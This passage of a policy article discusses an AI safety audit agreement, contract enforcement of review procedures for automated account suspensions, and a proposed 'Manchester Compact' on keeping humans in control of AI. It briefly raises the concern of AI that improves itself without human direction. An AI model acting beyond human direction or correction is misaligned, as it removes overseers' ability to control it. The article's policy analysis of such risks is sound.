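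The agreement covers the safety of the most advanced models, including cybersecurity and biological threats, but not suspensions or dismissals. Its structure would suit those decisions quite well, but auditors would have to measure them against a standard that the company didn't write. Under the agreement, auditors assess whether a company's controls work "as intended", and software that suspends 20,000 people a month without review might be working exactly as its owner intended.

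A promise is worth more if a company makes it to its own customers, because they may be able to enforce it in court, as the families suing UnitedHealth hope to do. A legislature could require companies to put their review procedures in their terms of service, so that users could sue for breach of contract.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" in which governments would promise that humans will always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: AI that does what people want and that they can correct, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Britain hopes the G20 countries will sign the compact in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That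 will be difficult, because Trump has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. People could keep control of such systems and still let them close users' accounts, so the compact would not help a suspended courier unless negotiators added a clause on decisions about individuals. Britain could propose one, but it would first have to explain why, in February, it loosened its own general ban on solely automated decisions.
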